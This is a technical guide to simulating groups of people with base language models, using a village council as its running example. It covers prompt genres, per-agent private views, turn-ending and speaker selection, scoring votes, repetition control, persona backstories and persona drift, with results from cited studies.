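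The interview format works well for finding out what an agent thinks but poorly for a quarrel, because answers are long and one person only asks questions. Formal minutes provide order and decisions, but they summarize speech ("Mr Hallam raised concerns about access") and leave out most of what makes talk lifelike. The village example therefore uses a typed-up recording, which keeps the formal meeting but gives people's exact words. Official records also tend to be courteous and to finish with the close of business, so a model may end the meeting early.

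A play script lets characters act as well as speak, since it includes stage directions. But playwrights introduce secrets in order to reveal them, so a council written as a drama will probably reach confessions and a crisis sooner than a real council would. A chat log has short turns, timestamps and interruptions, and suits a simulation of a group of friends. The labels "User" and "Assistant" mark conversations with AI systems, so a simulated villager's label should be a name instead.

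Genre also limits how a simulation can represent time and action. Kang and colleagues note that most dialogue in the training data is either short or spread out over separate messages, and that records of one person over months are rare outside journals and diaries. They are exploring simulated diary entries to represent how a person changes. They also argue that a model should be better at reporting what a person has just done than what the person will do, because people often don't do what they say they will. On this argument, a program that needs Peter's vote should move the clock past the meeting and have him tell his wife how he voted, instead of asking him beforehand. They offer no measurements for either idea, but both follow from the way a base model learns.

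### Examples instead of rules

In a transcript, three short, unpunctuated messages do the job that rules such as "keep it short" or "don't use punctuation" do in a chat prompt. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) developed this technique to make base models answer questions as assistants do. It places a general preamble and the same few pairs of instruction and answer before every new question, with the answers rewritten in a consistent style. Base models then answer better and produce less repetition and irrelevant text. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* found that three examples drawn at random from a carefully curated collection worked at least as well as the hand-written ones. A simulation uses the same technique with examples of people talking.

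Post-training seems to weaken a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) scaled down the strength of instruction tuning in several families of models. The weakened models did better on tasks they had to learn from a few examples in the prompt, and somewhat worse at following instructions. This fits the practice of prompting base models with transcripts and instruction-tuned models with instructions, although the tasks were classic language benchmarks, not conversations.

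The model may copy the content of examples as well as their form, a drawback that rules don't have. If all the sample turns mention the church, the church will keep coming up. Varying the topics while keeping the style constant reduces this risk. As the simulation runs, the agents' own turns soon replace the seed turns as the main examples, so a dull or repetitive stretch becomes an example for later turns.

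### One call for the scene or one call per agent

A base model that has finished Maria's line will go on to write Peter's and Aisha's unless it is stopped. The researcher can let it write the whole meeting in one call, or stop it after each turn and use a separate prompt for the next speaker. Researchers also generate whole scenes with tuned models. For example, one prompt in *When2Speak* (2026) gives 14 rules for generating a complete group discussion, including that each participant should have a distinct personality.

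The two methods differ in what the model can see. Let h be everything that has happened in the scene and kᵢ what only agent i knows. In a single call, every utterance u comes from

p(u | h, k₁, …, kₙ)

whoever is speaking. With a call per agent, it comes from

p(u | hᵢ, kᵢ)

where hᵢ is the part of h that agent i witnessed. If nobody has private knowledge and everyone witnesses everything, the two expressions are the same. On a public forum, then, stopping a base model after each turn and resuming from the same document changes only who picks the next speaker. As soon as anyone has a secret, the single call gives it to every character.

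In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) compared writing a whole two-person scene in one call with giving each character its own prompt. They ran 450 conversations for each method on GPT-3.5 and on Mixtral-8x7B, neither of them a base model, and GPT-4 graded how far the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10. GPT-3.5 scored 8.44 with whole scenes and 6.95 with separate prompts, and human judges found the whole scenes more natural. Characters in whole scenes succeeded partly because the model used information that no participant could have had. In one task, two strangers at a party had to find out whether they shared a friend. On average, the friend's name first came up 13% of the way through whole scenes and 39% of the way through conversations with separate prompts.

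Access to both characters' secrets doesn't explain the whole difference between whole scenes and separate prompts. In a further condition, each character had its own prompt but could see the other's goals and secrets. This did about as well as whole scenes on the shared-friend task, but significantly worse on haggling over second-hand goods. Whole scenes ended in a deal 94% of the time, against 30% with separate prompts. A single model writing both sides seems to steer them towards agreement. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on whole-scene scripts and then gave each character its own prompt again, the characters had learned to agree. They made deals 93% of the time but hardly improved at finding the shared friend. Neither 94% nor 30% is a human rate, so the experiment shows how much the method changes the result, but not which method simulates bargaining more accurately.

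The researchers also found it hard to tell which method other simulations had used. They had to read the code of the virtual town where Isabella Rodriguez holds her party to learn that its initial version generated conversations with whole-scene calls. They ask others to state the method they used and how much each agent can see. One call per agent is the sound choice for a study of rumour, persuasion or negotiation, where the result depends on who knows what. A whole-scene call is still useful for drafting seed turns or for a scene in which everyone knows the same things.

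### Building each agent's private view

An agent's view is the document that the program assembles before that agent speaks. The program can build it from a single log of events:

1. Record each event once, with its time, its place, its wording and a list of the agents who witnessed it. Aisha's remark at the meeting has three witnesses. A word between Peter and Aisha in the car park has two.
2. When an agent is due to speak, select the events on whose lists that agent appears. If Peter left before item 5, his document has nothing from item 5, and perhaps a line about driving home.
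3. Write the selected events out in the chosen genre, with the agent's private knowledge in a place where such a document would have it. Maria's notes can mention the county's letter, while Peter's version needs a different typist or none.
4. End with the agent's open label, generate the turn, and add it to the log with its own list of witnesses.

Before a long run, it is worth searching each agent's view for facts that only other agents should have. Zhou and colleagues print an example of a separate prompt for Donovan, one of the party guests. It lists the other guest's goal as "Unknown", but its background section includes that guest's secret, a family oil fortune that he has rejected. A program that hides other agents' goals but not their biographies would cause this kind of leak.

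*The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) describes free-running networks of 64 to 4,096 agents, most of them small models trained further on social-media posts. An agent saw a recent thread only if someone it followed had taken part. In some runs, the researchers also put the agent's own answers to an opinion survey into its context. Almost every message was then about the survey question, and the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell simulated threads from human ones rose from 94.3% to 98.4%. A private fact in a short prompt can thus dominate what a character says. Maria's letter should be one line among the ordinary business of her day, and a program should leave out private facts that are irrelevant to the current scene.

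Filtering the log controls only what an agent has learned inside the simulation. The model was also trained on encyclopedias and textbooks, and Kang and colleagues report that it is hard to make either base or tuned models "unknow" things that a particular person wouldn't know. Even if Peter never hears about the county's letter, he may still quote highways law more accurately than most farmers could.

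## Controlling who speaks and when a turn ends

A transcript prompt that ends with "MARIA:" makes Maria the next speaker, but it doesn't stop the model from writing past her reply. The model might have Maria say that nobody is asking Peter to drive over the church, then write Peter's retort, Aisha's compromise, a vote and the time the meeting closed. If the program stored all of this as Maria's turn, one model call would have generated lines for three people, and Peter's and Aisha's lines would have come from a prompt containing Maria's private information, including the county's letter.

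*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) describes the same fault in simulated interviews, where base models answered open questions about a person's life. Some answers repeated the question or contained comments from other speakers. In others, the interviewee asked the next question and answered it. The models also added web code and unrelated text, such as a credit to a website user for hurdy-gurdy sounds.

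### Ending a turn

Kang and colleagues reduced each base model's output to a single turn in four steps:

1. Give the generation software a list of stop strings, pieces of text at which it cuts off generation. Theirs were the next "User:" or "Assistant:" label, the marker before a Reddit username, and the boundary between threads.
2. Remove any speaker label at the start of the output, in case the model has written "MARIA:" again before her words.
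3. If the text still runs on into a later labelled turn, keep only the first utterance.
4. Discard the output if nothing is left.

In a scene with several agents, each stop string should begin with a line break, so that generation stops at "PETER:" only when it starts a line. The list should include the current speaker's own label, because a model that writes "MARIA:" a second time has begun a new turn. Base models also invent speakers, such as a clerk or a member of the public, so the program should also check for any short label at the start of a line, whether or not it belongs to an agent. Stopping at every line break is simpler and works for a transcript with one line per turn, but in a forum thread it would cut every post down to its first paragraph.

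The software also needs a maximum turn length in case no label appears. A turn that reaches the maximum usually breaks off in mid-sentence, and the researcher's limit then determines how long that person talked. These turns are worth counting because the text may have turned into an essay or an advert.

Kang and colleagues discarded empty output, which suited them because they wanted replies to compare with human ones. In a running society, an empty turn could mean that a person has nothing to say, and a program that always samples again forces that person to talk. *Multi-Party Chat* (2023) describes three models, one for each character, that produce either an utterance or silence. The three were seldom all right at once, so a tie-breaking rule often chose the speaker. It is therefore better to handle silence when the program chooses the speaker than to ask every agent whether it has something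 to say.

### Choosing the next speaker

Conversation analysts studied recordings to work out how people take turns speaking. *Who Speaks Next?* (2024) applies three of their rules to AI agents playing a murder-mystery game. The current speaker may select the next one, for example by asking someone a question. If the speaker selects nobody, anyone may start. If nobody starts, the current speaker may go on. A simulation program can approximate this by following a fixed schedule, by letting the model write the next speaker label, or by scoring every agent's label and drawing one at random according to the scores.

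**A fixed schedule** gives everyone a turn in a set order, or alternates between two people. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used alternating turns to simulate pairs of people arguing about controversial topics. The human data alternated too, because the researchers had merged consecutive messages from the same person. Under a schedule everyone gets the same number of turns, so a speaker can dominate only by talking longer. If Maria asks Peter a question and Aisha is next on the list, Aisha speaks. A schedule is fine for a structured debate, but it rules out any finding about who gets heard. Choosing each speaker at random with equal chances also gives equal shares in the long run, and in a three-person scene it picks the right speaker only a third of the time.

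**Letting the model write the label** takes the least work. The prompt ends after the last turn's line break, the model writes "PETER:" and his words, and the program stops generation at the next label. People can interrupt, dominate or fall silent, according to how such scenes usually go in the training data. But the model writes the label and the line from the same document, so unless everyone knows the same things, the program has to keep the label, discard the line and generate Peter's words again from a prompt containing only what he knows. The model may also choose someone who isn't in the simulation. People who already speak often will probably keep doing so, because language models tend to repeat whatever recurs in the context. Two people who have been arguing for twenty turns can shut out the rest.

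**Scoring the labels** keeps the model's judgement about the scene but limits the choice to the agents. Let ℓᵢ be the log-probability of agent i's label at the end of the transcript. The program gives agent i the floor with probability

P(i) = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the agents. Suppose Aisha has just said "You don't combine in March, Peter", and the model gives log-probabilities of −0.4 to Peter's label, −1.6 to Maria's and −3.0 to Aisha's own. These invented values correspond to probabilities of about 0.67, 0.20 and 0.05, which add up to 0.92. Dividing each by 0.92 gives Peter a 73% chance of speaking next, Maria 22% and Aisha 5%. The program draws one of them and then assembles that agent's private view for the actual line.

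The missing 0.08 is the probability of everything else the model might write at that point, such as a new speaker, a note about the weather or the end of the meeting. This probability is worth recording at every turn, because a rise to 0.5 would mean that the transcript no longer reads like a conversation among these three people.

The program should score the whole label, including the colon, and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens without averaging them, since the sum gives the label's actual log-probability. It should do this on a version of the transcript without anyone's secrets. It should then draw the next speaker at random according to the resulting probabilities. Always choosing the most probable label would turn Peter's 73% into certainty and exaggerate whatever dominance the model predicts. Raising the temperature of the draw makes the chances more equal, and at T = 2 they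 become 55%, 30% and 15%. Because the temperature partly determines how unequal the conversation will be, a researcher who adjusts it should report the value.

*TurnGPT* (2020) predicted turn changes from token probabilities in a similar way. It added a token for each speaker to small GPT-2 models, trained them on dialogue, and used the highest probability among the speaker tokens as the chance that the turn was about to end. A base model given a transcript with speaker labels needs no special tokens, because the labels are ordinary text.

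There is good evidence that the words of a conversation carry much of the information about who speaks next. Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, found that language models predicted the next speaker in recorded meetings better than both people and models trained for the task. The language models had no sound, video or training on such meetings. The earlier conversation was especially important for this task, and both people and models struggled where turns changed quickly.

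*Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) argues that next-speaker prediction works when someone has been addressed but falls short when people choose to speak for reasons of their own. After "I went to Disneyland last weekend", several people might reply, and the earlier conversation doesn't determine which. Sampling the speaker from a distribution avoids requiring one right answer, but the reasons are still missing from the transcript. If Peter has just learned privately that he will lose a contract if the lane closes, his label scores no higher in the public transcript. A program could account for private stakes by scoring each agent's label in that agent's own view, but those scores come from different documents and aren't strictly comparable.

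Neither study shows whether the shares of talk in a long simulation match those in a real group. *MPCEval* (2026), a benchmark for generated group conversations, includes measures that could help check this, such as whether the next speaker has been addressed by name or has spoken recently, and how similar the current discussion is to what that person has said before. A researcher can compute these, along with each person's share of the turns, for a simulation and a comparable human transcript. If the simulation's recency scores are much higher, two people are probably monopolising the talk.

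### Getting votes, actions and numbers

Some steps of the simulation loop need an answer that code can read. An assistant-tuned model can return one in a fixed format. With a base model, the program writes the sentence up to the answer and scores each possible ending. In the lexical task described earlier, Binz and colleagues wrote "You press" after each string of letters, followed by the key the participant had chosen, so they could read the model's probability for each key directly. In the village, the program could add "Peter Hallam voted" and score "for", "against" and "to abstain" with the same formula as for the speaker labels.

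As with labels, it is important to check the total probability before normalising. If the three endings together have a probability of 0.03, the model would almost always have written something else, and the percentages mean little. Rewording the sentence until most of the probability falls on permitted answers fixes this. Numbers should be scored with a full stop, as "1." and "10.", because "1" is also the beginning of "10". Each vote also needs its own copy of the transcript, without the other votes, because a model continuing a list that reads "Dunn, for; Khan, for" is likely to write another "for" whatever Peter thinks.

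The program can instead ask the agent through an interviewer's line. It copies the agent's view, adds the interviewer's question and the agent's open label, reads the answer and deletes the copy. Only the result goes into the shared log, and only if it is a public event. Leaving the question in the agent's context could steer everything the agent says afterwards, as the survey answers did in Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues' networks.

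Moon and colleagues used this kind of prompt to get dollar amounts from base models. In the dictator game, a player decides how much of $10 to give to a stranger whose political party they know. The simulated players, each with a long backstory, received the same instructions as the people in two earlier studies. The prompt also included a question and answer about the current year. In the 2014 study, people gave members of their own party an average of $0.67 more than members of the other party. With the researchers' full method, the base version of Mistral-Small gave $0.72 more. For the 2019 study, the human gap was $2.40 and the simulated gap was $2.38.

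The simulated gaps matched the real ones better than the simulated amounts did. In the 2014 version, simulated players gave between $0.56 and $0.82 more than real ones, whichever party they and the recipient belonged to. This error doesn't matter in a study of partisan bias, but it would accumulate in a simulated economy where agents pass money back and forth. The wording of the question also had a large effect. Replacing the 2014 instructions with those from 2019 widened the simulated gap by $1.18, while changing the stated year widened it by only $0.40. A researcher who tries only one wording can't tell how much of the result comes from it.

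Kang and colleagues advise asking what a character has just done, not what the character will do. This applies to amounts as well as votes, so the program can move the clock to just after the decision and ask "How much did you give?" Moon and colleagues' prompts asked how much players wanted to send, which is consistent with the advice because in a laboratory game, players send money by giving their answer.

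When a program asks agents in a shared world what they did, their replies also settle what happened, so they can conflict. For example, Peter might report that he drove his combine down Mill Lane while Aisha reports that she padlocked the barrier. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) avoids this in its simulation software, Concordia. Agents describe what they intend to do, and a separate model called the game master determines what happens, resolves conflicts and updates quantities such as money. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) restricts Concordia agents further by having them choose each action from a multiple-choice question. For base models, a workable compromise is to ask what the agent did when the act is entirely within its control, such as a vote, a gift or a message. For anything else, the program can let the agent report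 only an attempt ("I went down to the lane to") and apply the rules of the world to determine the result.

### Endings, loops and sampling settings

A base model may also end the document by producing its end-of-document token. Developers commonly put this token between documents that they join into one training sequence, so a model that continues past it tends to start something unrelated. The program should therefore always stop generation there and leave the token out of the next prompt. In a council meeting, it may be reasonable for the model to close the session, and the program can move to the next scene. If the study requires fifty rounds, the program can set the token's probability to zero, but the model will then have to continue a conversation that had reached a natural end. It is usually better to give the transcript a reason to continue, such as a new agenda item or a message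 the next morning.

Forum threads often end without any such token. Instead, the model writes a moderator's notice that the thread is locked, a list of related posts, or the title of a new thread. These need their own stop strings, which is why Kang and colleagues included the thread boundary among theirs.

Repetition is harder to stop because no particular string marks it. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the probability of a model repeating a sentence rose almost steadily with the number of copies already in its context. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), ten copies raised a sentence's probability significantly in every model tested, and even one repeated token was enough to start the effect. A transcript prompt relies on much the same tendency when it sets an agent's style through a few sample turns. In a simulation, this tendency can also lead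 Maria to thank Aisha for her comment in every turn and to say little else by round 20.

Exact matching won't catch all repetition. *Learning to Break the Loop* notes that repeated sentences often contain small changes or have an end-of-document token between them. It is more reliable to count the four- or five-word sequences a new turn shares with the last twenty turns.

The sampling settings affect how often loops and stray text appear. Greedy decoding carries the highest risk of loops, since the model cannot stop repeating a phrase once it becomes the most probable continuation. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found that this effect was weaker for longer runs of words but still significant under greedy decoding. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* and Moon and colleagues both sampled at temperature 1.0. At that setting, top-p sampling at 0.95 removes most of the improbable tokens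 that can send a turn off course, but it also removes some rare words and misspellings that make the text lifelike.

A repetition penalty lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. One common form is

s′(w) = s(w) − α n(w)

where n(w) counts how often token w has appeared and α sets the strength. In a long transcript this can do more harm than good. With α = 0.2, a token that has appeared 20 times loses 4 points, which at temperature 1 multiplies its odds against an unused token by about 0.02. If the penalty applies while the model is choosing a speaker, the most talkative agent becomes almost unable to speak. It also discourages "the", full stops and the name of the lane under discussion. A penalty should cover only recent text, leave out speaker labels and common words, and stay switched off while the program scores labels or votes.

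### How faults add up

A fault that looks rare in a test of single replies becomes common in a society. Suppose 2% of turns leave the genre after all these precautions. A simulation with 10 agents and 50 rounds has 500 turns, so about 10 of them will be bad. If faults are independent, the chance that a whole run has none is

0.98⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one run in 24,000. Half of all runs will have had their first bad turn by the 35th turn, in the fourth round. For an even chance of a clean run, the fault rate would have to fall to about 0.14%, or one turn in 720.

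Faults probably aren't independent, because a bad turn stays in the context. After a block of web code, for example, the next speaker's most probable line may be a comment on the code or more code. If each bad turn raises the fault rate of all later turns by 0.2 percentage points, the expected number of bad turns rises from 10 to 17. With an increase of 0.5 points, it rises to 44. The chance of a clean run stays the same, because only a fault can raise the rate.

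Chuang and colleagues measured a related effect in assistant-tuned models. They had GPT-4o mini write debaters' messages, first with a real human conversation as the history and then with conversations the model had written itself. The average similarity in meaning to the real person's messages fell from 0.49 to 0.42, and the average distance from the person's stance grew from 1.13 to 1.25 points on a scale five points wide. Replacing most of the human-written posts in the history as well made little further difference (0.41 and 1.30). The share of messages on topic also fell, from 91% to 71%, but this is not clearly a fault, because real participants stayed on topic only 58% of the time.

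The most useful precaution is to check each turn before it enters the log and resample it if it fails. A check that catches 19 out of 20 bad turns would cut the fault rate from 2% to 0.1%. A 500-turn run would then average 0.5 bad turns, with about a 61% chance of containing none. Simple code can spot markup, web addresses and unknown speakers, but catching a fluent paragraph from the wrong kind of document requires reading it, which an assistant-tuned model can do.

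## Giving each agent a persona and keeping it over a long run

A turn can pass every check for markup, web addresses and unknown speakers and still be inconsistent with the agent's character. For example, Peter Hallam might tell the village council in round 3 that his son works in Leeds, then remark in round 40 that he never had children. Both lines are fluent and plausible for a farmer, so only a reader who remembers round 3 would notice the contradiction.

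### Why a list of traits fits many people

Suppose the prompt describes Peter as a 58-year-old farmer, widowed, stubborn and suspicious of the county council. Thousands of real people fit that description, and a base model, as a mixture of speakers, spreads its predictions over all of them. When Aisha asks who will take on the farm, the description gives no answer, so the model has to supply one. With invented numbers, let the probability be 0.4 for a son who has moved away, 0.3 for a daughter who works on the farm and 0.3 for no children. The chance that two runs give the same answer is

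0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34

If the description leaves five questions of this kind open, the chance that two runs agree on all five is 0.34⁵, or about one in 220. The two runs therefore contain different men with the same age, job and temper. If a researcher reruns the meeting with a different proposal for the lane, any change in the outcome could come from the differences in Peter as well as from the new proposal.

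Within one run, the model mostly keeps to Peter's first answer as long as it stays in the transcript. If the program cuts the line about Leeds when it shortens the transcript to save space, there is a 66% chance that Peter describes a different family the next time someone asks about the farm. The program therefore has to copy each new fact about Peter into a part of his view that it never cuts. A note in his own words is enough: "Told Aisha about Tom being in Leeds. She thinks he'll come back. He won't." Aisha heard the remark, so her view needs it too. The witness list in the event log shows who else heard it.

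The note should record what Peter said separately from what is true. If he tells the others that the farm is doing well while he has a letter from the bank about his debt in his kitchen, his view has to include both the claim and the debt. Otherwise the model may later write him as if he had never made the claim, or as if the farm really were doing well.

An assistant-tuned model can do the clerical work of listing new claims after each turn and comparing them with the notes. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, turn this comparison into a score. A judge model J compares each of a speaker's lines r_t with every earlier line r_i by the same speaker, and returns 1 if the two are compatible and 0 if they aren't:

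C = (1/(T − 1)) Σ min J(rᵢ, r_t)

The sum runs over lines 2 to T, and the minimum over all earlier lines, so one contradiction gives a line a score of 0. The average can still be high despite a serious fault. If Peter speaks 50 times and contradicts himself once, about his own child, he scores 48/49, or 0.98. For a simulated society, counting the contradictions and reading them is more useful.

### Building a backstory by interview

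A longer description leaves less about the persona unspecified. Kang's Berkeley doctoral dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models* (2026), proposes having base models write these descriptions as first-person life stories. In the first version, a base model answered a single open request such as "Tell me about yourself". With these stories in the prompt, base models reproduced the spread of answers to Pew Research Center surveys more closely than with earlier kinds of persona description, including for under-represented groups. A later version replaced the single request with an interview, which produced longer, more coherent stories and more consistent personas.

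Moon and colleagues used the interview version in five steps:

1. Interview. The program gives a base model a first question, which asks for the story of the person's life, and the model writes an answer. The program adds the next question, and the model answers with the whole interview so far in view. The ten questions come from the American Voices Project, a Stanford oral-history study, and go on to turning points, friends, neighbourhood, daily routine, politics, race, health, vaccination and depression.
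2. Reject. An assistant-tuned model, Gemini 2.0, gives each finished interview a yes or a no. The program discards those with code, markup, factual inconsistencies or text that isn't an interview.
3. Survey. The researchers put a short demographic questionnaire to the persona. GPT-4o looks for the answers in the backstory. If the persona says "I'm a proud Democrat", the program records the trait as certain. If the text doesn't mention a trait, a model estimates a probability for each option.
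4. Match. The program pairs each participant in the human study with one backstory from a larger pool.
5. Play. The matched backstory goes before the game instructions, and the base model continues as that person.

The score for pairing a persona with a participant is the probability that the persona has all of the participant's traits:

w = P(trait 1 matches) × P(trait 2 matches) × … × P(trait k matches)

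A persona might give her age as 34, and her story might suggest an 80% chance that she is a Democrat and a 50% chance that she has a degree. Her match with a 34-year-old participant who is a Democrat with a degree scores 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing of personas and participants with the highest total score. An invented village has no participants to match, but a researcher can draw rows of age, occupation and vote from census and election tables and match backstories to those rows.

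Base models are better than assistant-tuned models for interviews that produce a backstory because they will describe a life that has gone badly. Moon and colleagues cite an analysis of assistant-written personas that found hardly any words for hardship, social difficulty or unhappy experience. A backstory is ordinary text, so one model can play a person that another model invented. Moon and colleagues took their backstories from three models, including Llama-2-70B, an old base model that they did not use in the games.

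The method doesn't guarantee a coherent backstory. In one of the two that Moon and colleagues print, the speaker is 18 and in the second year of college, but was born on 31 March 1984 and left high school in 2003. Someone born on that date turned 19 in March 2003. The other speaker, a conservative from Seattle, begins four of the ten answers with "Sure,", as an assistant does when it complies with a request. It helps to read a sample of the accepted stories before building a population from them.

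### How backstories performed in partisan games

Moon and colleagues compared backstories with three shorter ways of giving a base model the same demographic traits: a list of questions and answers ("Q: What is your political affiliation? A: Republican"), a short first-person biography ("I am a Republican"), and the same biography in the second person ("You are a Republican"). The simulated people played the dictator game and the trust game. In the trust game, a player sends part of a stake of ten dollars or raffle tickets to a stranger, the amount triples, and the stranger decides how much to return. In both games the player knew the stranger's party, and the researchers measured how much more players gave to members of their own party.

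The table compares these gaps for Qwen-2.5 72B, one of three base models, with the gaps in the human studies. Each row lists the game, the year of the human study and the party of the givers.

| Game and givers | People | Backstory | Questions and answers | First-person biography | Second-person biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator 2014, Democrats | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.66 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Dictator 2014, Republicans | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
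| Dictator 2019, Democrats | 2.46 | 2.58 | 2.14 | 1.83 | 1.77 |
| Dictator 2019, Republicans | 2.33 | 1.87 | 1.60 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| Trust 2015, Democrats | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Trust 2015, Republicans | 1.22 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Trust 2019, Democrats | 2.11 | 2.14 | 1.51 | 1.60 | 1.79 |
| Trust 2019, Republicans | 1.76 | 1.38 | 0.65 | 1.13 | 1.08 |

Backstories come closest to the human gap in all eight rows. Across the three models, they come closest in 21 of 24 cases, and their average distance from the human gap is 0.17, compared with about 0.5 for each of the other methods. Short descriptions do worst on Republicans. In the 2014 dictator game, real Republicans gave their own side $0.65 more than the other side. This gap was $0.11 to $0.30 in the nine simulations with short descriptions and $0.58 to $0.73 in the three with backstories.

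All three exceptions involve Mistral-Small, the smallest model. In two of them, the question-and-answer list came only slightly closer to the human result than the backstories did. For Democrats in the 2014 dictator game, the list gave 0.79 and the backstories 0.86, against 0.66 in people. For Republicans in the 2015 trust game, the list gave 1.17 and the backstories 1.37, against 1.22 in people. The backstories clearly failed in the third case, Democrats in the 2019 trust game, where they gave a gap of 1.49 against 2.11 in people. The first-person biography gave 2.20.

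All of these simulations, whether they used short descriptions or backstories, also included an interview question that states the year of the study and a step Moon and colleagues call consistency filtering, in which an assistant-tuned model checks the output. They then removed these two steps one at a time, using Mistral-Small with backstories. The figures are the average gap over both parties.

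| Human study | Neither step | Filtering only | Year only | Both steps | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator 2014 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Dictator 2019 | 1.14 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 2.38 | 2.40 |
| Trust 2015 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Trust 2019 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.08 | 1.75 | 1.94 |

Backstories alone reproduced between 4% and 58% of the human gap, so the close match depends on combining them with the stated year. Moon and colleagues write that either step alone improves the dictator results, but stating the year alone moved the 2014 gap further from the human one and slightly reduced the gap in the 2019 trust game.

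It is somewhat unclear why the filtering works, because they describe it in one place as removing implausible or inappropriate responses and in another as restating the persona's identity and group membership during a long simulation. Repeating someone's party before asking for money could make any agent more partisan, and since every gap in the "neither" column was too small, this would look like an improvement. However, with both steps in place, the two dictator gaps each came close to their own human figure, which a uniform push towards partisanship wouldn't achieve. Moon and colleagues also warn that a consistency filter needs care, because real people contradict themselves.

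### Group averages and individual people

Binz and colleagues appear to have found the opposite, that describing a participant barely helps a model predict their choices. They placed a short interview before each participant's transcript in Psych-201, covering age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire responses where these were available. They then measured how much the interview improved each model's predictions. The benefit ranged from a Cohen's d of −0.02 to 0.02 for both base and assistant-tuned models, and was negligible even in studies of child development, where age is known to matter.

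The two results can both be true, because a trait can shift the average of a group while revealing very little about any one member. Suppose that older people give $0.70 more than younger people in some game, and that within each age group the amounts have a standard deviation of $2.50. If the groups are equal in size, someone who doesn't know a player's age makes a typical error of

√(2.50² + 0.35²) ≈ $2.52

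and someone who does know it makes a typical error of $2.50. The improvement is about 1%. Yet a simulation that uses age correctly would reproduce the whole $0.70 difference between the groups, which is the kind of quantity Moon and colleagues compared.

Unlike the backstories, the transcripts in Psych-201 contain everything the participant has already done in the session, and forty earlier choices probably reveal more about a person than an age and a nationality. Binz and colleagues also gave true facts about real individuals, in a few short answers. The backstories are long, but they describe invented people who share a few traits with the participants, so they can't contain anything else about the participants they stand in for. The backstories' advantage must come from making each simulated person coherent and the population varied. Neither study tested whether a long, true life story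 helps a model predict the person who told it.

Backstories are a reasonable way to make a simulated society resemble a population, but they don't justify claiming that an individual agent will do what the real person it represents would do.

### How a persona fades

Moon and colleagues' players made one decision and stopped. An agent in a society has to remain the same person while the transcript grows. Take ten agents who each speak in fifty rounds, and suppose that a turn averages 60 tokens and a backstory has 2,500. After 500 turns the talk comes to 30,000 tokens, and the backstory's share of the context is

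2,500 / (2,500 + 30,000) ≈ 7.7%

Peter's own lines add 3,000 tokens of evidence about how he talks, but the other nine agents have written 27,000. Their text is 83% of everything the model sees when it writes his next line, up from 45% after 50 turns. Influence isn't proportional to token count, since text at the start of a context tends to count for more than text in the middle, but the balance does shift toward the other agents as the run goes on.

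Assistant-tuned models usually drift from their personas toward their default helpful character. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a simulated patient with depression who becomes cheerful after a single turn, and a simulated school pupil who starts to reason like a postgraduate. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) includes a conversation between two assistant-tuned agents, one playing a client anxious about money. By its second turn, the client is asking the adviser, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Luo and Laban suggest that training has taught these models to help and explain but has given them little practice at being the person who needs help. Other researchers have found a direction inside such models, which they call the Assistant Axis, that tracks how close a model is to its default character.

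A base model has no assistant character to fall back on. If Peter's backstory stops influencing the model, it will still predict a plausible speaker for the document, who could be a typical parish councillor or someone who talks like the other nine agents. Moon and colleagues attribute some of the drift in base models to developers training them on short stretches of text. If ten assistant-tuned agents all drift towards the same helpful character, the society's averages would shift in that direction. Ten base-model agents that become more alike may leave the average tone unchanged but lose the differences between people, which matters most in studies of disagreement. This contrast is an inference from how the two kinds of model are trained, because the studies of long conversations below all used assistant-tuned models.

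### Remedies tested on assistant-tuned models

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of remedies. Four assistant-tuned models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical observer scale from 0 to 54. Without any remedy, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so most of the persona's visible symptoms had gone after 14 replies.

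Leins and colleagues tried three kinds of message to the student agent: a repeat of the whole persona description, a fixed two-sentence reminder to stay in character, and a short instruction about whichever behaviours had faded, written by a separate model that compared the latest ratings with the first ones. After the first interventions, repeating the persona slowed the decline by 35% to 38%, the reminder by 22% to 27%, and the specific instruction by 87%, but none stopped it. Sending the first two kinds of message only when the ratings had dropped worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule.

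The program removed each message after one reply, and the effect seems to have worn off quickly. With the persona repeated on the fixed schedule, the average rating rose by 0.8 points across the intervals that contained a message and fell by 5.2 across the others. The 5.2-point fall includes the steep decline before the first message, so it overstates the contrast.

The correcting model worked from the same 18 questions that the judges used for the final score, so the 87% may partly reflect coaching to the test. There was also no human comparison. A real student with ADHD might show fewer symptoms late in a chat, after describing the day's mishaps, and keeping the rating constant would then make the simulation less realistic.

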